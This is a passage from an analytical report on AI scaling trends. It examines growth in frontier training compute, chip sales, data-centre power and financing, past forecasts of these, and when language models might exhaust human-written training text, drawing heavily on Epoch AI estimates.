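AlphaGo Zero also made later estimates of growth too low, because a trend line that starts near it is too shallow, just as one that ends at it is too steep. Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.2x a year since 2018 when it excluded AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master, and 3.3x a year when it included them.

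Training compute also grew because researchers began to spend closer to what they could already afford. AlexNet trained on two consumer graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. By 2018, according to OpenAI, the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. Spending can grow thousands of times in six years when it starts at $1,000, because a laboratory can find the extra money in its existing budget. Another thousandfold increase takes spending into the billions, and for that a laboratory needs investors and new data centres.

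OpenAI knew that most of the growth came from using more chips in parallel. Its post describes runs on 1 to 8 chips between 2012 and 2014 and on 10 to 100 in the next two years. OpenAI argued that compute could still grow a lot, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. That was true, but global spending was a poor guide to what one company would spend on its next model. Breaking the trend into its inputs, as Moore did in 1975, would have shown that improvements in price-performance contributed little and that the forecast depended almost entirely on budgets continuing to multiply.

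Epoch AI gives a similar explanation for the slowdown around 2018. Until then, experiments were small compared with the available computing power. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown depends on which models one includes.

### Which models count as the frontier?

The fitted growth rate depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, researchers cite it widely or it sets a record on a recognised test. Its frontier models were among the ten largest ever trained when they came out. The doubling times here are calculated from Epoch AI's growth rates.

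| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
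| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |

Over five years, the slowest of these rates gives growth of about 400-fold and the fastest about 77,000-fold. The fastest is misleading for the same reason as OpenAI's estimate. Language models started out much smaller than the largest game-playing systems and caught up around 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. Until then, they grew faster than the general trend because they were catching up, and that extra growth could not continue.

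Sevilla and colleagues chose their very large models by eye, then found a statistical cut-off that reproduced the choice. The ten-largest rule is better because it leaves less to judgement and gives almost the same answer with the top 5 or top 15. It still requires a decision about outliers, and forecasters have to make it before they know which models were outliers.

The newest estimate is that training compute for the five largest language models at any time has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Its data are less certain than those behind the 2018 estimate. OpenAI's researchers confirmed most of the 2018 figures with the people who had built the systems, but developers now rarely publish training compute. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, partly from its test scores. Such errors change the estimated growth rate fairly little.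 If the latest models really used three times as much compute as estimated, growth over five years would be 6.2x a year instead of 5x, and if they used a third as much, it would be 4x a year.

Estimates of training compute are particularly uncertain for the latest models. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, probably used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be more than twice Grok 4's compute and almost exactly on a line growing 4x a year from GPT-3. If growth had been 5x a year, the largest run of June 2026 would have used nearly four times as much compute as Mythos 5. But the Mythos 5 figure is a guess, so it can't show that growth has slowed.

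### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

A single company's next model can fall well below the trend. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and another increase of that size would have put GPT-5 at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use very large amounts of compute for post-training, and Epoch AI expected total training compute to rise again once OpenAI did.

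Training compute also covers only the final run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were using much of their compute for such experiments, to find the best training method before paying for a long run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of total compute spending, which includes running models for customers, at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

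Size was also a poor guide to which model was best. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but, according to Transformer, was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. A forecaster could therefore accurately predict the size of the largest training run and still misjudge which models would be best, particularly if developers keep moving compute from the final run to other uses.

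### What forecasters expected in 2022

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks. They were 89 experts in various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Only about 30 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions about the price of compute and the cost of the largest AI experiment, and few of the experts specialised in AI.

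Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the answers with those of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast similar quantities in 2020 for Bio Anchors, a model of when AI might transform the economy.

| Quantity | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Cotra, 2020 | Estimated outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million by end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $40 million for GPT-4; perhaps $190 million by end of 2024 |
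| Doubling time of that cost | 8.4 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (from 2025) | 7 to 9.5 months |
| Compute per dollar (FLOP) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 5 × 10¹⁷ for GPT-4 |
| Doubling time of compute per dollar | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (2025–2100) | 1.7 years since 2023 |

Hadshar judged that chips in 2023 already offered more compute per dollar than the superforecasters had expected for 2024 or Cotra had expected for 2025. The superforecasters were further off, partly because their question asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Some superforecasters also used old data and unknowingly forecast prices higher than those already available. Like the forecasters of internet traffic and computers' electricity use, they started from an incorrect estimate of the current level.

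The forecasts rank differently when judged by the cost of actual training. Dividing GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by its $40 million cost gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This is lower than chip specifications imply, because chips in a large run work well below their top speed and also need servers and networking. If price-performance tripled between GPT-4 and 2025, a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. By this measure, the superforecasters were too pessimistic by a factor of two at most, and Cotra was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The forecasts of how fast prices would fall cover decades, so three years of faster progress are only weak evidence about their accuracy.

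The spending forecasts were much further off. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still open, at an estimated cost of $40 million. That was already more than the median superforecaster expected the largest training run to cost by the end of 2024. The experts' median was $60 million, according to Hadshar. Nobody has published a reliable cost for the largest run of 2024, but extending Cottier and colleagues' trend from GPT-4 gives about $190 million. By that estimate, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of more than five and the experts' by a factor of about three.

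The superforecasters' growth rate was even further from the outcome than their starting figure. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million gives about $300 million in 2050. If costs have grown between 2.4x and 3.5x a year since GPT-4, Grok 4 cost between $300 million and $730 million. The largest training run therefore probably passed the 2050 forecast in 2025.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 3 on the same estimates. Her near-term expectations were further off. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million. She cited OpenAI's 2018 trend to support her forecast. By 2022 she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely.

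She might have been closer than these estimates suggest, because her forecast also included runs that companies keep secret. Cottier and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. She forecast that spending would double only every two and a half years after 2025. If costs keep growing at close to their recent pace, they will soon exceed her forecast.

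Many superforecasters reached such low figures by applying a modest multiplier to the current cost, according to their teams' written reasons. One team observed that the cost of the largest run had stayed at around $10 million for years, and that PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, had cost about as much as AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Both statements were roughly true, but AlphaZero was an outlier for its time. The training cost of language models had been growing quickly throughout those years and had only just caught up with it.

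As reasons to expect little growth, forecasters also cited Lyzhov's finding that models had fallen far below the 2018 trend, and Carey's calculation that costs would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 if that trend continued. But Carey had shown only that costs could not keep rising tenfold every year or so. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would not reach even his $20 billion limit for a private company until 2030.

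## Will chips, power and money slow the compute trend?

Training compute has grown about 5x a year, while the supply of AI chips has grown about 2.5x. Training compute can't outpace chip supply forever, but forecasters disagree about when chip supply will start to slow it. Limits on chips and power have so far held developers back less than a careful 2024 study assumed. By late 2026, the strongest signs of a slowdown were in financing and construction.

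### How long can training runs outgrow the supply of chips?

If the largest training run grows 4.5x a year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.3x, the run's share of the stock nearly doubles every year (4.5/2.3 is about 1.96). Starting from an illustrative 2%, the share would reach 100% in a little under six years. After that, the run could grow no faster than the stock, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.5 months to 10.

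The starting share has little effect on this calculation, since starting from 1% adds only one year. The gap between the growth rates matters far more. If the stock grows 3x a year, the share takes nearly ten years to reach 100%. The real ceiling is also well below 100%, because companies compete for chips and need many of them to serve customers. With a ceiling of 26%, which Epoch AI has used as a best guess, the run's growth would have to slow in less than four years.

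In May 2026, Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, including compute for research and for customers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier. Its computing power grew faster than that, about 4x a year, because newer chips do more per watt. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Together the two companies probably used 15% to 20% of the AI chips in operation. If their share starts at 20% and their compute keeps growing 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they will use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years.

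Beyond that point, growth of 4x a year would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper computing. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth would slow but not stop, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat.

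### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to find the physical limits. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | One developer gathers 2 to 45 GW across several US sites |
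| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents are available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images, video and audio supplement text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Developers keep current chip and network designs |

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model's layers have to run in order and each batch of training data must wait for the one before it. Beyond some size, a run would take too long no matter how many chips it used. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first constraint to limit growth.

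Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts of power. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

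Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives the 26% ceiling, or about 8 GW. The 30 GW is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. AI would get about 11 GW if total capacity grew 10% a year and nearly 60 GW if it grew 20%.

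The power assumption now looks too low. At the study's growth rate, AI data centres in North America would have gone from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 8 GW by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips already sold worldwide would draw over 10 GW, excluding servers and cooling. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's total draw at tens of gigawatts. About three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* was in the United States. If that share holds for all AI chips, the US alone was probably using at least 15 GW, roughly twice what the study implied.

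The chip assumptions have held up better. Epoch AI expected advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory to limit production, and later found that they were the bottlenecks in 2025. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027, and even at 1.5x a year it would do so by the end of 2029.

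However, a run of that size in 2030 would not show that the compute trend had continued. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so growth of 3x a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. The current pace of 5x a year would reach about 3.5 × 10³⁰, which is above the top of the study's range for power. The study's figures therefore imply that the current pace could not last until the end of the decade, even though a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible.

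Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a follow-up for Google DeepMind, which again concluded that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome. The 2024 study did not forecast whether anyone would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, which is now the hardest part of the question.

### One series of chip sales, two growth rates

Epoch AI puts growth in quarterly chip sales at 3.3x a year since 2022 and 2.5x a year since 2024. The higher rate includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, sales grew roughly 6x as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It averages that surge with slower growth before and after.

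The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. In the Epoch AI sales data, growth up to the third quarter of 2025 was 3.7x a year from the same quarter of 2022, 3.1x from 2023 and 2.9x from 2024. Part of this difference arises because the database includes chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, which makes growth across that date look faster than it was. Those chips made up about a quarter of the computing power recorded in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, but on these figures it could have raised the 3.3x rate by about a tenth.

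Over five years, the higher rate implies four times as much growth as the lower one. The 90% interval for the older estimate runs from 2.7x to 4.1x, which excludes the newer estimate. The interval reflects how far the points scatter around one straight line and doesn't account for the possibility that the data follow two lines with different slopes.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, Epoch AI reported in November. One quarter from one supplier can't show whether overall growth has slowed, but forecasters who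 look only at Nvidia's sales could mistake a gap between products for a change in the trend.

### The largest data centres

Training is easiest when a developer's chips are in one place, so the size of the largest site matters as well as the world total. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. In Epoch AI's list of sites, it rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic and one of the recent record holders, had about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

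*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, reached a similar rate by comparing the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips that OpenAI planned to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The planned system would have about 160 times the raw computing speed, which works out to growth of 3.55x a year.

Training compute has grown faster than the computing power of individual sites mostly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that leading language models' training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplied by the sites' growth of 3.3x a year, that gives 4.6x, close to the 5x observed for training compute. Once runs reach the nine-month limit around 2027, the compute used in a single-site run would grow only as fast as the site, doubling every seven months instead of every five.

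The size of the largest site is a fairly soft limit, because developers could spread a training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The 2024 study estimated that synchronising data centres on opposite sides of the United States would add only about a tenth of a second to each update of the model, and that enough fibre-optic cable would be cheap compared with the chips.

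Announced plans suggest slower growth ahead. Epoch AI's list has SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million in January 2028, which is a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. Companies may still announce a larger site, but construction would need to be under way soon for it to open by January 2028.

### Chips for training or chips for customers?

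The same chips train models and run them for customers, whose demand grows every month. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model. The range depends mainly on how much text each request contains. Estimated demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

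Those ranges overlap, so demand may already have exceeded supply. Demand appeared to be growing about 10x a year and supply 3.4x, so the ratio of demand to supply was roughly tripling each year. Even if chips could have produced five times as many tokens as customers wanted, demand would have caught up in about 18 months at those rates.

The demand figure is weak, though, because it comes partly from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed, which mix short search summaries with long programming tasks. Some of the growth also came from models becoming cheaper to run, so it isn't growth in demand at a fixed price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shortage. It reported in April that Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and that paying customers were facing usage limits and outages.

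A shortage of this kind could slow training even while the total stock of chips grows quickly. The 2024 study assumed a company would put 80% of its chips into a large training run. If customers were paying enough that the company could spare only half its chips, the power available for that run in 2030 would fall from 8 GW to 5 GW.

### Paying for the chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do much of the building. Epoch AI found that their capital spending on property and equipment was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion of cash left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, although its operating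 cash flow had risen 30%.

Companies can keep spending more than they earn if others will lend them money or buy their shares. FactSet (2026) describes all five turning to debt, new shares and leasing, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. But the gap between spending and cash flow would widen quickly. If both were $700 billion a year when they crossed, the same growth rates would leave a gap of about $330 billion after one year and nearly $1 trillion after two. To keep funding that gap, investors would at some point have to expect much larger profits than these companies have ever made.

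Forecasters have underestimated AI capital spending before. According to The Next Web, analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Extrapolation did better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the large cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

In November 2026, however, EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030. SemiAnalysis's main reasons were that leading AI developers had added recurring revenue more slowly in the third quarter and that lenders and investors had become less willing to finance AI infrastructure, particularly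 projects without a large cloud company behind them. It gave less weight to delays to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity that was due to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

In the new forecast, spending grows only about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. If chips keep delivering 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, the computing power sold annually would double every 17 to 23 months instead of every nine. The old forecast also implied a slowdown, with spending growing about 21% a year over the same period, so both forecasts conflict with extending the 2.5x trend to 2030.

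One quarter's revenue is weak evidence about 2030, and the forecast, which fell 40% in one revision, could presumably rise again. But the details of the revision make the financing explanation more credible. SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 estimate for Nvidia's computing revenue by 66%, but did not change its forecasts for Amazon's chips in 2027 and 2028 or for Broadcom's shipments. Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies, whose funding has become riskier.

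Leading developers are in a stronger position. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. Both assessments could be right. If small cloud companies can't borrow, total chip sales could slow while the largest developers keep growing by taking a larger share. Those developers would then reach the limit in the share-of-stock calculation sooner.

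### Higher prices and longer lead times

Shortages normally raise prices, and high prices attract supply. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which gives cloud companies a reason to build more capacity. Suppliers have responded to rising prices before. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, and memory makers switched production from ordinary memory to the kind AI chips need. TSMC also had plenty of room to divert more production to AI chips, since the H100s due in 2024 needed only about 5% of the output of its lines for that class of chip.

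Electricity is affordable too. The 2024 study estimates that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, or 40% by 2030. A developer that has already spent billions on chips will pay that rather than leave them idle. But paying more doesn't always speed up construction. Transmission lines in the US take about ten years, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

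Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases a forecast on these delays. It estimates how long a developer must wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
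| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. The argument is that investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once, so they will invest in stages and wait to see the returns from each stage. Longer lead times make those waits longer. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess with longer lead times was 2035.

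The date when OpenAI would reach $1 trillion depends on how the delays add up. If every tenfold increase took one year longer than before, it would be about 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate and gets 2035. It acknowledges that the extra delay per tenfold increase could be half as long as it assumed, and that some projects move much faster than average. For example, xAI's first Colossus data centre took 122 days to build.

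Events since then have mostly gone against this forecast. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, rather than 2.2x. In its article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its list of sites now shows Hyperion reaching full size in January 2028. These results are still early. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was decided on a year or two before, so a slowdown due to lead times would appear later, and the 5.8 GW of delayed projects falls in 2027 and 2028.

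If new capacity starts growing more slowly, rental prices should help identify the cause. If the problem is chips, power or construction, the hourly price of renting an AI chip should stay high or rise, because customers will be competing for too few chips. If prices fall instead, it is more likely that developers' revenue has disappointed and investors have pulled back. In that case, quicker permits or more power plants would do little to restore the trend.

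## Has AI run out of training data, as forecast?

AI developers have not run out of text. A well-known forecast from 2022 was that they would use up the supply of high-quality writing before 2026. Training datasets did outgrow the forecast's estimate of that supply on schedule, but the forecasters had counted only a small part of the text that models can learn from. Their revised estimate is that developers will reach the limit around 2028. Developers have also found ways to manage with less new human writing, though none fully replaces it.

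### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared how fast training datasets and the stock of available text were growing. The largest language dataset held about 2 trillion words in October 2022, and dataset size had been doubling roughly every 16 months. The stock of text was growing by only about 7% a year, so datasets would eventually catch up.

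The forecast date depended on how much text there was. The researchers defined good text as writing that had passed a filter such as an editor, peer review or readers' upvotes. To estimate how much existed, they added up digital books, scientific papers and public code, which they assumed would supply 30% to 50% of the total, based on the make-up of existing datasets. That gave about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. For text of any quality, they combined five rough models, and the estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words.

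Using the paper's central estimates, datasets would have reached 9 trillion words in the second half of 2025. Its simulations, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, gave median dates in 2024, and its abstract says that good text would probably run out before 2026. Fortune (2024) later described this as a 2026 cutoff. The paper forecast that text of any quality would last until between 2030 and 2050.

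### Why the date moved to 2028

Epoch AI, the group behind the forecast, revised it in June 2024 and moved the date when good text would run out from 2024 to 2028. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than collections of books and papers. Because web text is so abundant, this finding multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Experiments had also shown that models can learn from the same text several times, which multiplied the useful stock by another two to five.

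For the new estimate, Villalobos and colleagues put the text on pages that search engines index at about 510 trillion tokens. After removing low-quality text and adjusting for training on the same text more than once, they arrived at an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If repetition accounts for a factor of two to five, the stock contains 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text.

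They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when datasets would use the whole stock. They found that datasets were growing 2.4x a year, or tenfold in a little over two and a half years, so even a tenfold range in the stock moves the date fairly little.

The 2022 forecast was about right on when training datasets would outgrow its estimate of the data supply, but that estimate was much too low. It put the supply at nine trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. According to dataset sizes collected by Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, passing that limit almost exactly when the simulations predicted. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion.

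Their paper had listed among its limitations the chance that someone would find a better way to extract good text from poor sources. The mistake resembles the one behind the chip industry's Red Brick Wall, since in both cases the limit applied to one material and engineers found another.

### How much text does a training run need?

In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but was trained on over four times as much text, and it performed better. DeepMind's experiments suggested that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

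Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With one parameter for every 20 tokens, this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens, the square root of 10²⁶ / 0.3. Conversely, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)². Epoch AI puts the limit at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens.

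Because compute grows with the square of dataset size, the need for text doubles half as often as compute does. If compute grows 5x a year, datasets have to grow only 2.2x, doubling every ten months instead of every five. The largest datasets have grown at close to this pace, about 2.5x a year from GPT-3's 370 billion tokens in 2020 to Qwen3's 36 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI gives a faster rate of 3.7x a year for language datasets in general.

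Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers, and training it on extra text makes up for much of the performance it loses by being smaller. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version used more than 200 tokens per parameter, over ten times the compute-optimal amount. Epoch AI calculated that a developer maximising profit might use up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount. The table shows how using more tokens per parameter brings the limit forward, assuming that compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and that all of it is used to train on text.

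| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute that uses up 300 trillion tokens | When the largest run gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Early 2028 |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | Early 2027 |
| 200 | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | Mid-2026 |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | Early 2025 |

A developer short of text can also do the reverse and train a larger model on the same dataset. The usual formula for pretraining loss shows how far this can go:

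loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term towards zero but leaves the last one unchanged, so progress levels off. Epoch AI estimates that with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute before that happens, though they would be expensive to run.

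### What is a repeated token worth?

The 300 trillion figure already includes repetition, so it depends on how much a model learns from reading the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers summarised their results in a formula for U different tokens that a model reads once and then repeats R times:

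equivalent fresh tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

By this formula, four passes over a text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition raises that multiple above 16.

However, the formula cannot describe cases where repeating data makes a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that with enough passes over the same text, a model starts to overfit, so its predictions keep improving on the training text but get worse on new text. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of such cases but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

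Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times the number of parameters, divided by the number of different tokens, so repetition harms larger models sooner. They then tested the settings each formula gave for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The 2023 formula gave seven passes with 950 million parameters, and theirs gave three passes with 2.2 billion. The larger model was clearly better at predicting unseen text.

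In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much fresh text would produce the same loss as repeated text. In a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five passes when models had up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when they had 300. At those points, five passes are worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, compared with 4.5 times by the 2023 formula, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times instead of 7.8.

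These values are still roughly within the factor of two to five that Epoch AI allowed for. If five passes over the data are worth 3 times as much as one pass, rather than 4.5 times, the largest possible training run shrinks by a factor of 2.25. That brings the limit forward by only about six months if compute grows 5x a year.

Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the dataset grew in proportion to the model. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats out.

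Better training methods can reduce the amount of text a model needs. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They found that weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero, should be up to 30 times stronger than usual. They estimated that combining this with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, could match the best result of standard methods with about a fifth of the text. Lovelace and colleagues also found that weight decay at ten times its usual strength reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

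If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the limit by about two years. Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times the size of the one in Kim and colleagues' main experiment. They project that the saving would persist with more text, but nobody has published a test close to that scale.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also have a model write new training text, often by rewriting an existing document as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. In 2024 Epoch AI thought synthetic text reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, but there is now evidence that it helps in other fields too.

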